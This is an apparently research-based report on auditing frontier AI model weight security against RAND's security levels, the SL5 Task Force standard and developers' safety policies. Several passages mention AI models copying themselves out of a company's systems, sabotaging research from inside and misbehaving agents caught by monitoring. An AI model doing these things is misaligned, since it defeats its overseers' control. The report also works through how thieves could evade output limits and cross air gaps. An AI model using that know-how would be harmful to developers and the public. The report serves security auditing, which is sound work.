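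SL5 allows developers to keep the weights either on a completely isolated network, which RAND intended mainly for training and research, or in a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Ordinary HSMs are tamper-resistant devices that use encryption keys without revealing them. RAND's proposed modules would hold the weights themselves, support only running and fine-tuning the model, and have no way of releasing the weights. RAND expected all production use, including public access over the internet, to run on these modules, but it knew of no existing implementation in 2024. A company selling access to its model therefore had no ready-made way to meet this SL5 requirement that year.

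RAND also says the modules' tamperproof enclosure should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which an auditor probably can't use as written. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and it is generally understood to have four levels. If so, no product can conform to Level 6. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest. An auditor could ask RAND what it intended, or could use Level 4 but should then disclose the substitution. RAND adds that conforming to the standard may not provide sufficient protection, and recommends getting advice from national security agencies.

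### How much data can leave

At SL3, staff must work with the weights through an interface that makes copying them difficult. RAND suggests three ways to do this. The developer can limit staff to functions that its security team has reviewed, let them run any code but restrict how much data comes out, or let them work freely on an isolated network.

Limiting output takes advantage of the size of the weights. Even an intruder who can run any code on the server still has to get a huge file out under the limit. RAND's example limit is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, across all output. RAND then describes two ways of setting the limit, which give very different results for a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model.

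The first is a server that releases 400 KB an hour. Over a year, it releases 400 KB × 24 × 365, or about 3.5 GB, which is 0.35% of the weights and well within the ceiling.

The second is a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with accounts capped at, for example, 50. One researcher could take out 12 GB a year, or 1.2% of the model, which exceeds the ceiling. Fifty could take out 600 GB, or 60%. A separate SL3 rule allows 100 people to have this type of access, so a developer that gave each of them a quota could lose 1,200 GB a year, more than the entire model.

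RAND defends the quota by arguing that theft would take too long to be useful. This is convincing for a lone employee, who would need 83 years to remove 1 TB, but with fifty accounts used together it would take only 20 months. The quota therefore protects much better against one disgruntled insider than against a criminal group that has taken over many accounts, and SL3 is supposed to cover both.

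RAND also makes a unit error in describing 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably meant bytes. An auditor who enforced 100 bits per second would impose a limit almost nine times stricter than 400 KB an hour.

A thief may not need to steal the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which separate sub-networks handle different inputs, and 25% of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If a 1 TB model uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 GB, and a quarter of that is 62.5 GB. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real size, and preferably less.

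The table applies each limit to the full 1 TB and to an effective size of 100 GB.

| Limit | Data out in a year | Share of 1 TB | Share of 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| SL3: one account, 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| SL3: 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |
| SL4: 5% of the full size a year | 50 GB | 5% | 50% |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |

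With the tenfold reduction, even the slow server exceeds the 1% ceiling. To comply, it could release at most 1 GB a year, or about 114 KB an hour.

The limits at SL4 and SL5 cover more, though they look looser. At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware-enforced ceiling of 5% a year on all continuous connections between the protected storage and the outside world, but says the exact threshold needs more research. The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month applies to the isolated network and includes discs and paper as well as any electronic connection. Removals should be rare, and several people must review and approve each one. Because the 50 GB limit is fixed, it becomes stricter as models grow. It equals 5% a year for a 12 TB model.

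The SL4 ceiling could also interfere with ordinary service. For a 1 TB model, 5% a year is about 1.6 KB per second, or 400 tokens per second if a token takes up about four bytes. RAND mentions a limit of 100 tokens per second for one user's credentials, so four users at that rate would use up the allowance. A popular service would need many separate protected stores, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance, but an intruder who reached several of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

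Before testing an output limit, the auditor therefore has to settle several points with the developer:

- the size of the weights, the number of bits per weight and the reduction to apply
- the ceiling, since RAND's 1% and 5% are examples
- whether the ceiling applies to each account, each server or all copies together
- whether answers to customers count
- whether the period is a calendar year or any 12 months in a row, because a calendar limit allows two years' worth of data to leave around New Year

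The auditor should publish these choices, because "complies with a 1% limit" could otherwise describe very different systems. If the model's size is confidential, the report can give the reduction and the percentage without the number of gigabytes.

### Three tests written out

The tests below cover three SL3 controls. They assume a six-month audit period, except the test of the output limit, which needs a year. The limits come from RAND, and the rest is one reasonable way to test them.

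| Control | Evidence to request | Sample | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on access | Permission records from the login system and every place that stores weights; staff and contractor lists; approvals for copies | Everyone with access on seven dates, one of them unannounced; every authorised copy | No more than 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies; several people, including a key executive, approved each copy |
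| Critical updates | Device inventory; update and network access logs; vendors' release notices | Every device and every critical update, or at least 59 random pairs of a device and an update | Installed within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems, or access blocked from the deadline until installation |
| Output limit | A map of every interface to every copy; limit settings; data counts from equipment that researchers can't alter | All output for 12 months; a harmless test file sent through each interface | Total output below 1% of the agreed effective size; the equipment holds each test transfer to the limit |

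The main risk in testing the access caps is an incomplete list of people with access. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain an inventory of models and compare it with training job logs and deployment pipelines. This could reveal a forgotten checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) on a server that the permission records don't cover. The auditor should also count administrators who can give themselves access, even if they have never done so.

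RAND lets developers keep weights with a cloud provider at SL3 but says that no third-party service may have access to them. The auditor therefore needs to find out who holds the encryption keys. If the provider's staff can decrypt the weights, arguably either they count towards the caps or their access breaks the third-party rule.

To test the control on critical updates, the auditor first has to define "critical". RAND elsewhere uses the term for vulnerabilities that score 9 or higher out of 10 on a common severity scale, which would work here. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to sample repair tickets, update logs and change approvals to see whether the company fixed flaws on time. It sets no deadline and has auditors request the company's repair targets, so RAND's figures supply the missing deadline. A late update is not necessarily a failure, because RAND's rule is that an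 outdated device loses access. The auditor should compare the update logs with the network logs to see whether outdated devices kept their access.

If an auditor checks 59 random updates and finds none that were late and unblocked, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. At a rate of 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. In a fleet of 2,000 devices, a rate just below 5% could still leave almost 100 exposed to a given flaw, and an attacker may need only one. Update tools keep electronic records of every device, so it is usually better to check them all.

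For the output limit, the auditor should send the test file from two accounts at once and then in many short sessions, because a per-connection limit would miss both. The auditor should also confirm that the map of interfaces is complete. RAND warns that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, give users full access to the weights. If researchers run such software outside the restricted environment, the developer fails this control even if the equipment on the approved interfaces shows almost no output.

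## Rewriting Level 5 as formal requirements: the SL5 standard

Many of RAND's controls rest on examples and adjectives, so an auditor who tests them has to write part of the criterion. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to supply the missing criteria for SL5 by turning part of the level into requirements in a format that US government security teams already use.

The Task Force also made the target harder to meet. RAND's definition requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. The Task Force describes security that "could plausibly thwart" them, without "most" or "be claimed". Neither version includes a way to show that a system meets it.

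### The SL5 Task Force

The Task Force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, led it. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk that May, that it had around 40 people. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a figure of about 50 people, including decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data centre operators, chip providers and security engineers.

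The Task Force's mission is to give US AI companies the option to "activate SL5 within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". Companies would need suitable buildings, chips and vetted staff before they could switch, but they would not have to run at SL5 now. The Task Force planned to produce a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes. In May 2025, Thiergart wanted the option to exist within three years. The target in the standard is 2028 or 2029.

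Thiergart argued that AI companies can't simply copy government practice because US security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and strict compartmentalisation would slow research too much. She also doubted that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres. The Task Force therefore set out to reuse government methods where it could and design substitutes elsewhere.

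As with RAND's interviews, people from AI companies helped shape requirements that their own employers might face. Thiergart also has a stake in the standard's success because she now runs Security Level 5, a company that builds on this work.

### An overlay on the NIST catalogue

SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Many entries contain blanks, such as how often to repeat a check, that each organisation fills in. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular use, while the original text stays in force.

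NIST's control on "heterogeneity" requires a diverse set of technologies for whichever components the organisation specifies. The SL5 overlay specifies the devices that encrypt traffic between sites and requires at least two at each connection, in series and from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. An auditor can count the devices and check who made them.

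The format makes adoption easier for organisations that already follow SP 800-53, and it separates SL5's additions from the existing controls. Auditors can start from the assessment procedures that NIST publishes for the catalogue.

A web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4, lists 43 controls in 10 families. The paper published in May also contains 43 controls. Both are version 0.1.

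The overlay leaves many of NIST's blanks open. Of the 43 controls, 19 have a section that fills in at least one blank, 17 have blanks but no such section, and 7 have no blanks. The guidance sometimes narrows an open blank, but otherwise the developer chooses the value. Ten of the controls consist mainly of an instruction to apply SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chain risk, so an auditor has to get most of their detail from that document.

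### Why it starts with buildings, chips and staff

The first version covers measures that a developer must plan years ahead. Security features in AI chips, for instance, have to be in the design before manufacturing starts.

The SL5 standard requires any system with network access to SL5-protected information to be inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure that meets the US rules for rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and wireless devices are not allowed. Every entrance must have two interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. An auditor can inspect the enclosure and time the guards' response.

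The web edition lists five areas of work, which are network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Software security isn't one of them, although some controls cover which code may run. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, includes software alongside hardware, personnel and facilities.

The Task Force says that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary for SL5. Later versions of the standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret.

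### RAND's measures beside the standard's

The table compares five measures, some of which RAND's SL5 takes over from lower levels.

| Measure | RAND's 2024 benchmark | SL5 standard, version 0.1 | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | A completely isolated network for the weights | No outside connections to the "SL5 Network"; "Weight Enclaves" inside it exchange limited data with the rest | Clearer boundaries to check, but more of them |
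| Data leaving | 50 GB a month, including discs and paper | A hardware cap whose size the developer chooses; larger transfers go on encrypted physical media | Easier to test the mechanism, but no number |
| Secure hardware | A new module that holds the weights and can't release them | AI chips with protected memory, their own keys and signed code | Specific tests, but a weaker guarantee |
| Leaked emissions | Measures such as noise injection and time delays | Shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, or equivalent | A figure that a laboratory can measure |
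| Repeat screening | Every six months for people with access | Every 18 months in the lowest tier, every 13 in the highest | Both are easy to check, but the new interval is longer |

**Isolation.** The SL5 Network can span several sites but has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, each within a single facility. The Task Force calls the enclaves "air-gapped", yet they receive code from the wider SL5 Network and answer requests from it. An auditor therefore has to test the boundary between the network and the outside world, which should carry no traffic, and the boundary between each enclave and the rest of the network, which should carry only a little.

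An auditor can't confirm from a network diagram that a network is isolated. One expert told RAND that classified networks with automated leak testing had about 300 unintended communication events a year. The SL5 overlay keeps NIST's requirement to test for leaks but leaves the frequency blank, so a developer could comply by testing once a year.

The ban on outside connections means that the SL5 Network, unlike RAND's proposed modules, can't serve the public over the internet. A company that sells access to a model online would need to run a copy elsewhere, and an auditor should ask whether a claim of SL5 covers that copy.

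The standard requires hardware that physically caps how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the cap works even if nobody notices a theft. An auditor can test the cap by trying to exceed it. But the developer chooses its size, aiming to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales", and the Task Force lists the right threshold as an open question.

Two developers could choose very different caps. Suppose both have a 1 TB model. The first decides a thief should need at least a year to copy it out, so it sets a cap of about 32 KB per second. The second assumes a thief could compress the model to 100 GB and wants the theft to take ten years, so it sets a cap of about 0.3 KB per second. Both could say they had followed the standard, though under the first developer's cap a thief could copy out the compressed model in just over five weeks.

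RAND sets a crude but numerical monthly quota. Under the standard, transfers above the cap go out on physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards" and no quota. This is a weakness because physical media are a known way to cross an air gap. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years.

The Task Force adds protections to the AI chips instead of waiting for RAND's proposed module. Each chip must stop its host, the ordinary computer that controls it, from reading sensitive memory. The chip must also run only signed code and be able to prove its identity to other machines.

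The SL5 standard requires the developer to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that the proof of identity works and that the chip rejects unsigned code. An auditor can repeat all three. But the standard doesn't set a sample size, so testing two chips from a shipment of 10,000 would apparently comply.

It is harder to show that the approved code is safe. An attacker who controls the host might run several harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires developers to prevent this, for example by having the chip enforce an approved sequence. The standard also leaves open whether that is feasible for training and research. An auditor has to judge every combination of approved operations, whereas auditing RAND's module would mean looking for an output channel that shouldn't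 exist.

None of the 43 controls requires noise injection, time delays or RAND's eight independent layers of security. None limits the number of people with access either, although RAND does so from SL3 upwards. Later versions of the standard may add some of these measures, but until then an auditor who uses the standard alone would not check for them.

The Task Force also added requirements that have little to do with copying weights. Five controls deal with harmful material in incoming data, such as poisoned training examples (which RAND left out) or prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. A developer could therefore fail the standard on a point that doesn't affect its protection against theft, so the auditor should report such failures separately.

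### What the standard leaves unsettled

The government normally accredits rooms built to the rules that Red Zones follow, but the standard lets the developer's chief security officer or site security manager certify Red Zones instead. The Task Force lists as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An independent auditor would help, but only if the developer gave them access to both the finished rooms and the construction records, because some shielding is hidden inside the walls.

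To vet staff, the standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels and has employees complete a private version of the US government's background questionnaire. But a company can't search government intelligence files, and the Task Force calls private vetting "inherently limited". Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.

Government help may become available. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. The support it lists includes help with personnel vetting.

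For harmful data, the Task Force concedes that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". A developer could pass the control by installing a detector and documenting it properly, even if everyone involved knew that an OC5 attacker could evade it. The Task Force is also unsure whether chips with the required features will be available in time.

Meeting version 0.1 would therefore not show that a developer had reached SL5. A developer with all 43 controls could say that it has the measures with the longest lead times, but it would still need the rest of the baseline, and some of its controls would rely on technology that doesn't yet work well enough.

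### Uptake, rival designs and the lower levels

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says Thiergart's company is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. This suggests developers take the work seriously, but helping with a prototype is a much smaller commitment than adopting the standard.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since proposed a different design, in which purpose-built SL5 facilities run trained models. These facilities use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematically verified rules for communication between separate parts of the system. A facility could follow this design without matching the Task Force's controls, so a developer that claims SL5 should say which document it used.

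NIST is also working on AI security, including voluntary control overlays that aren't tied to classes of attacker. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes another voluntary NIST document, a draft on AI data centres that was open for comments until September 25, 2026. Mondaq expects that the final text could end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

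For SL3, auditors now have a much more complete set of requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 and is meant to take 6 to 12 months to implement. It has six times as many controls as the SL5 standard because the Task Force has so far written only the long-lead additions, so the counts can't be used to judge which level is stricter.

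RAND calls the SL3 document a "standardized framework", a clear move away from its 2024 disclaimers. The framework's 262 controls address 31 attack vectors, two more than the 2024 sorting rule places at SL3 or below. An auditor should therefore ask whether a developer's SL3 claim refers to the 2024 benchmark or the 2026 framework.

Neither the SL3 framework nor the SL5 standard sets requirements for SL4. An auditor testing an SL4 claim could start with the SL3 controls, but would have to take the measures against state attackers from RAND's 2024 list, which uses vague adjectives.

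## Matching a developer's claim to a level

Developers don't always say which RAND document they mean, and some don't mention RAND at all. They describe their security in their own safety policies, sometimes with numbered levels that resemble RAND's but are defined differently. An auditor therefore has to match the claim to a RAND level before testing it.

### How to read a claim

The auditor can extract five things from the developer's text:

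- the attackers it names, with any detail about their skills, money and access
- the attackers it excludes, sometimes only in a footnote or a change log
- the copies and environments it covers, such as checkpoints from training or servers that belong to a cloud provider
- the date and version
- the verb

The verb in a developer's claim determines what evidence could refute it. "Implemented" describes the present, so an auditor can refute the claim by finding that the control is missing. "Designed to" describes an intention, while "aligned with" describes only a resemblance, which is hard to refute. A developer that "recommends" a level has not claimed to meet it.

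The auditor compares each item with RAND's definition of the level and, separately, with RAND's benchmark for it, because a developer can adopt one without the other. The item is a match if the claim is at least as broad as RAND's text. It is a partial match if the claim covers only some of what RAND covers, and the auditor should record which part. It is a mismatch if the developer explicitly excludes something RAND includes. If the developer doesn't address the point, the result is undetermined and the auditor needs to ask.

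Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, went through five versions between February and July 2026. Outside comparisons of developers' policies therefore go out of date quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers and lists Anthropic's policy at version 2.2, which Anthropic has since rewritten completely.

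### Google DeepMind adopts the goals but not the lists

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 17, 2026), explicitly uses RAND's numbers to recommend a security level for each of five dangerous capabilities. It defines "security level N" as controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N". A footnote limits this alignment to RAND's goals and principles, excluding its benchmarks, and quotes RAND's disclaimer that the benchmarks are not a standard.

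This leaves an auditor with the half of RAND's scale that is harder to test. Google DeepMind could lack any particular SL3 control without contradicting its framework.

| Capability of the model | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helps low- to medium-resourced actors with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The actors it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
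| Helps substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Defenders can automate and society can adapt |
| Changes people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and social defences are viable |
| Has substantially accelerated AI development | 3 | A thief could progress faster to more powerful models |
| Can fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more capable systems |

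Google DeepMind defines a level 2+, which RAND's scale doesn't have, as SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". RAND groups the same two kinds of attacker in OC3, so anyone who read only the list of attackers would mistake 2+ for SL3.

Level 2+ covers the same attackers as SL3, but the rest of its definition is weaker. Its extra measures are "designed to address risks from" these attackers, whereas an SL3 system "can likely thwart" them. The definition gives only examples of what the level "may include", such as dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. An auditor therefore can't tell from the definition whether 2+ includes most of SL3's controls.

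Google DeepMind also doesn't promise to reach the recommended levels. It describes them as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and says the whole field must take on level 4. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the company commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks, which is a stronger commitment than the framework's wording makes.

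Google DeepMind can go ahead with a model that reaches one of these capability thresholds if the weights have the recommended security "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It could make that assessment because its existing measures match what other companies apply to similar models, or it could decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. An auditor could therefore find that a model's security is well below level 3 and still have to conclude that the company followed its framework.

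This matters for the Illinois audits due to begin in 2028, which largely test developers against their own frameworks. Unless Google DeepMind changes this wording, an auditor would need to see the company's reasoning for each model as well as its security controls. If the company used the alternative route, the auditor could check that someone made the assessment and what they based it on, but could not use a RAND level to determine whether it was right.

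The scope also differs slightly from RAND's. Google DeepMind wants its security measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft, and to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its framework for the risks from automated AI research, but uses the framework for those risks as the most useful reference available.

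### Anthropic's ASL-3 compared with SL3

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are its own groups of safeguards, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's Security Level 3. ASL-3 includes deployment safeguards, which make the model hard to misuse, and security safeguards, which protect the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, and published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) alongside it.

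Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, says that Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It no longer lists the attackers those protections should stop, so an auditor has to go back to version 2.2, from May 2025, for that list. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) quotes the relevant passages.

| Item | ASL-3 security, version 2.2 | RAND's SL3 | Result |
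|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Included | Included | Match |
| Insiders who can't get access to systems that process weights | Included | Included | Match |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Excluded | Included; the OC3 insider has "significant access" | Mismatch |
| State operations | Includes broad, untargeted ones; excludes those that target Anthropic | Not required | Match |
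| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Excluded | Beyond the means of OC3 | Match |
| Strength of the claim | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | "Can likely thwart" | Undetermined; neither has a figure |

The exclusions for states don't put ASL-3 below SL3, because RAND requires resistance to state operations only from SL4 up. If anything, ASL-3 goes slightly further by including untargeted state campaigns. The exclusion for non-state groups covers only those that can develop new attacks using zero-days and have the resources of a state, so ASL-3 is still meant to stop an ordinary criminal gang that buys a single zero-day.

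The mismatch on insiders is serious because ASL-3 excludes the employees who could most easily steal the weights. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an auditor would have found a much closer match with SL3. Version 2.2 then widened the exclusion in the same month that Anthropic first released a model under the standard.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in the policy's change log. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting technique that reliably defeats a model's restrictions) was more likely to lead to this than theft was, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it was mainly concerned about models sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require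 stolen weights.

These may be good reasons why Anthropic doesn't need SL3, but they don't show that it meets SL3. The first reason also depends on what a thief would do with the weights. An employee who published them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic wanted to prevent. Its argument assumes that few employees are both able and willing to do this.

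ASL-3 excludes insiders, but Anthropic still needs controls on their access. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, and a criminal group that takes over a researcher's laptop can do much of what the researcher can do. An auditor may therefore find that Anthropic has many of RAND's insider controls. Those controls would support a finding about outside attackers, but Anthropic has not claimed that they would stop a determined researcher.

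ASL-3 partly matches SL3. Anthropic claims that ASL-3 protects against the outside attackers in SL3 and some insiders, but explicitly excludes insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

### The list of measures that Anthropic promised

In an early version of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its implemented ASL-3 security measures after RAND's report came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, and critics later complained that no list had appeared.

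That complaint is now partly out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic described 17 groups of planned security controls, and the descriptions are still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It called them "non-binding", said many of the measures were already in place, and kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers. The May 2025 report covered how Anthropic had implemented ASL-3, and its first Risk Report, from February 2026, has an appendix on model weight security with a section on notable controls.

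The October 2024 list shows how a public description compares with RAND's benchmark:

| Subject | Anthropic's plan | RAND's SL3 benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Several people authorise it; access is temporary and needs a hardware key | Multiparty authorisation; caps of 100, 50 and 20 people by type of access | Partial: no caps |
| Research tools | No direct access to weights | A restricted interface, for example with an output limit | Partial: no limit given |
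| Software updates | Devices that miss critical updates face restrictions | Outdated devices lose access; two days as an example deadline | Partial: no deadline |
| Honeypots | Decoys, including fake weights | Decoys, such as fake weights | Match |
| Physical sweeps | "Regularly" | Hourly for intruders and monthly for devices, as examples | Partial: no interval |
| Red-teaming | A range of outside experts, who also simulate insiders | An elite, well-funded outside team with access to designs and code | Undetermined |
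| Repeat screening of staff | Not mentioned | Every six months for people with access | Undetermined |

The controls Anthropic plans are closely similar in kind to RAND's, but its plans leave out most of the numbers that would make them easy to test. An auditor should not record a missing number as a mismatch, because a company might, for example, have a two-day deadline for updates and choose not to publish it.

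The October 2024 list is also a plan, so Anthropic has not broken a promise if it has since dropped one of the 17 groups. The Risk Reports are a better starting point for an audit because the current policy requires Anthropic to keep its practices in line with the measures it describes there or report noteworthy changes.

### SL4 as a recommendation to the whole industry

Anthropic writes in its current policy that "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" would likely be necessary for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

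Both mentions are in a column of "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader could easily mistake these recommendations for commitments. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column. For the weapons threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development and fund experimental security projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers, but it does not specify a RAND level.

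*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind and safety would suffer.

Some commitments depend on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, "along the lines of" the industry recommendations. This could in effect require security close to SL4. An auditor would first have to establish that Anthropic was in the lead, which Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to know.

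The recommendation also departs from RAND's SL4. For automated research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. RAND's levels are cumulative, so SL4 still covers industrial spies, including those working for a competitor that complies with the regime. An auditor should record a mismatch on this point even if a developer followed the recommendation exactly.

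### When the weights are in another company's cloud

RAND says that no third-party service may have access to the weights at SL3, and it prefers a dedicated cloud. But Anthropic sells Claude both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anyone matching a claim to SL3 has to decide whether the staff of those companies count as outsiders, insiders or neither.

Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in late 2025 that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at Anthropic's cloud providers. Claude is available in many of the providers' regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres. With an executive's backing, an espionage team could alter access logs or redirect traffic to a machine it controlled. Once it had unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude, it could extract the weights "without too much difficulty".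 He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka summarised a later message in which Clinton pointed to the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

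Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, made the second argument in more detail. He read "insider" to include people with authorised access who work at other companies, and cited a definition by the US agency CISA. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. At these capability levels, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, who would not have a cloud executive's help.

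Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which would seem to include a technician with physical access to the server. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the wording was different. On his reading, the technician isn't a sophisticated insider, so ASL-3 still has to stop them. He guessed that the technician would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was "not personally confident of that".

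Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the text. Version 3.4 doesn't define "insider" and no longer contains the disputed list. An auditor testing Anthropic's ASL-3 claim would therefore need the company to state in writing which cloud staff the claim covers.

The developer's definition of "insider" matters much less for a comparison with SL3, because RAND includes both insiders and outside criminals at that level, and its third-party rule applies whatever the developer calls the provider's staff.

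The auditor needs to find out whether the staff can read the weights. Encrypting the stored files is not enough, because an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use, but RAND doesn't require it at SL3. A developer that uses someone else's cloud may therefore have to rely on the provider's own controls over who can enter the room, who can log in to the machine, and who outside the provider, if anyone, can check the access records.

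The auditor should ask to see the provider's evidence on each of these points and the contract terms that give the developer the right to inspect it. If the provider refuses, the result for the copies it holds is undetermined. The claim may still hold for copies on the developer's own premises, but the auditor should limit the finding to those copies.

An espionage team at a cloud provider would also combine a gang's skills with an insider's access, and its budget might be well above the OC3 limit. Some of what Habryka describes may therefore be beyond what SL3 is supposed to stop.

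### Claims without a RAND number

The High and Critical labels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe how dangerous a model could be, not how well OpenAI protects its weights, so neither corresponds to a RAND level. If OpenAI says it has the safeguards for a High model in place, an auditor cannot match that claim to a RAND level without knowing which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, whether those include staff with access, and which copies of the weights the safeguards cover.

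Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to set a security goal naming the attackers their measures should stop. The goal has to include insiders and outsiders without state backing. SL3 covers a similar pair of attackers, but RAND specifies their numbers and budget, while "non-state" could mean anyone from a teenager to a crime syndicate. Two signatories could set very different goals, so an auditor has to compare each company's goal with RAND's definitions. METR's example framework would make this easier because it explicitly calls for RAND's SL3 goals.

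### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how secure a developer is. Habryka inferred where Claude's weights are stored from the regions where cloud companies sell the model. He inferred that the data centres lacked special precautions partly from a report in which Anthropic recommends protections that are mostly not standard practice. Both inferences are reasonable, but neither rules out private arrangements between Anthropic and its cloud providers.

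Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft has an espionage team capable of the theft, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. These are one person's guesses, and the second is about motive, which no audit of Anthropic's controls could test. He also suspected, with less confidence, that weaker security at Microsoft would let in many attackers without state capabilities. He based this on Microsoft's reputation.

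Anthropic's Risk Reports now give outsiders more information for checking its claims. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that shares the name of the report it discusses, notes that offline monitoring (checking records after the event) doesn't cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. Anthropic uses this monitoring largely to catch misbehaving AI agents, so the gap is only indirect evidence about protection against theft. It would still matter for an SL3 claim, because an insider could use a sensitive cluster without being monitored.

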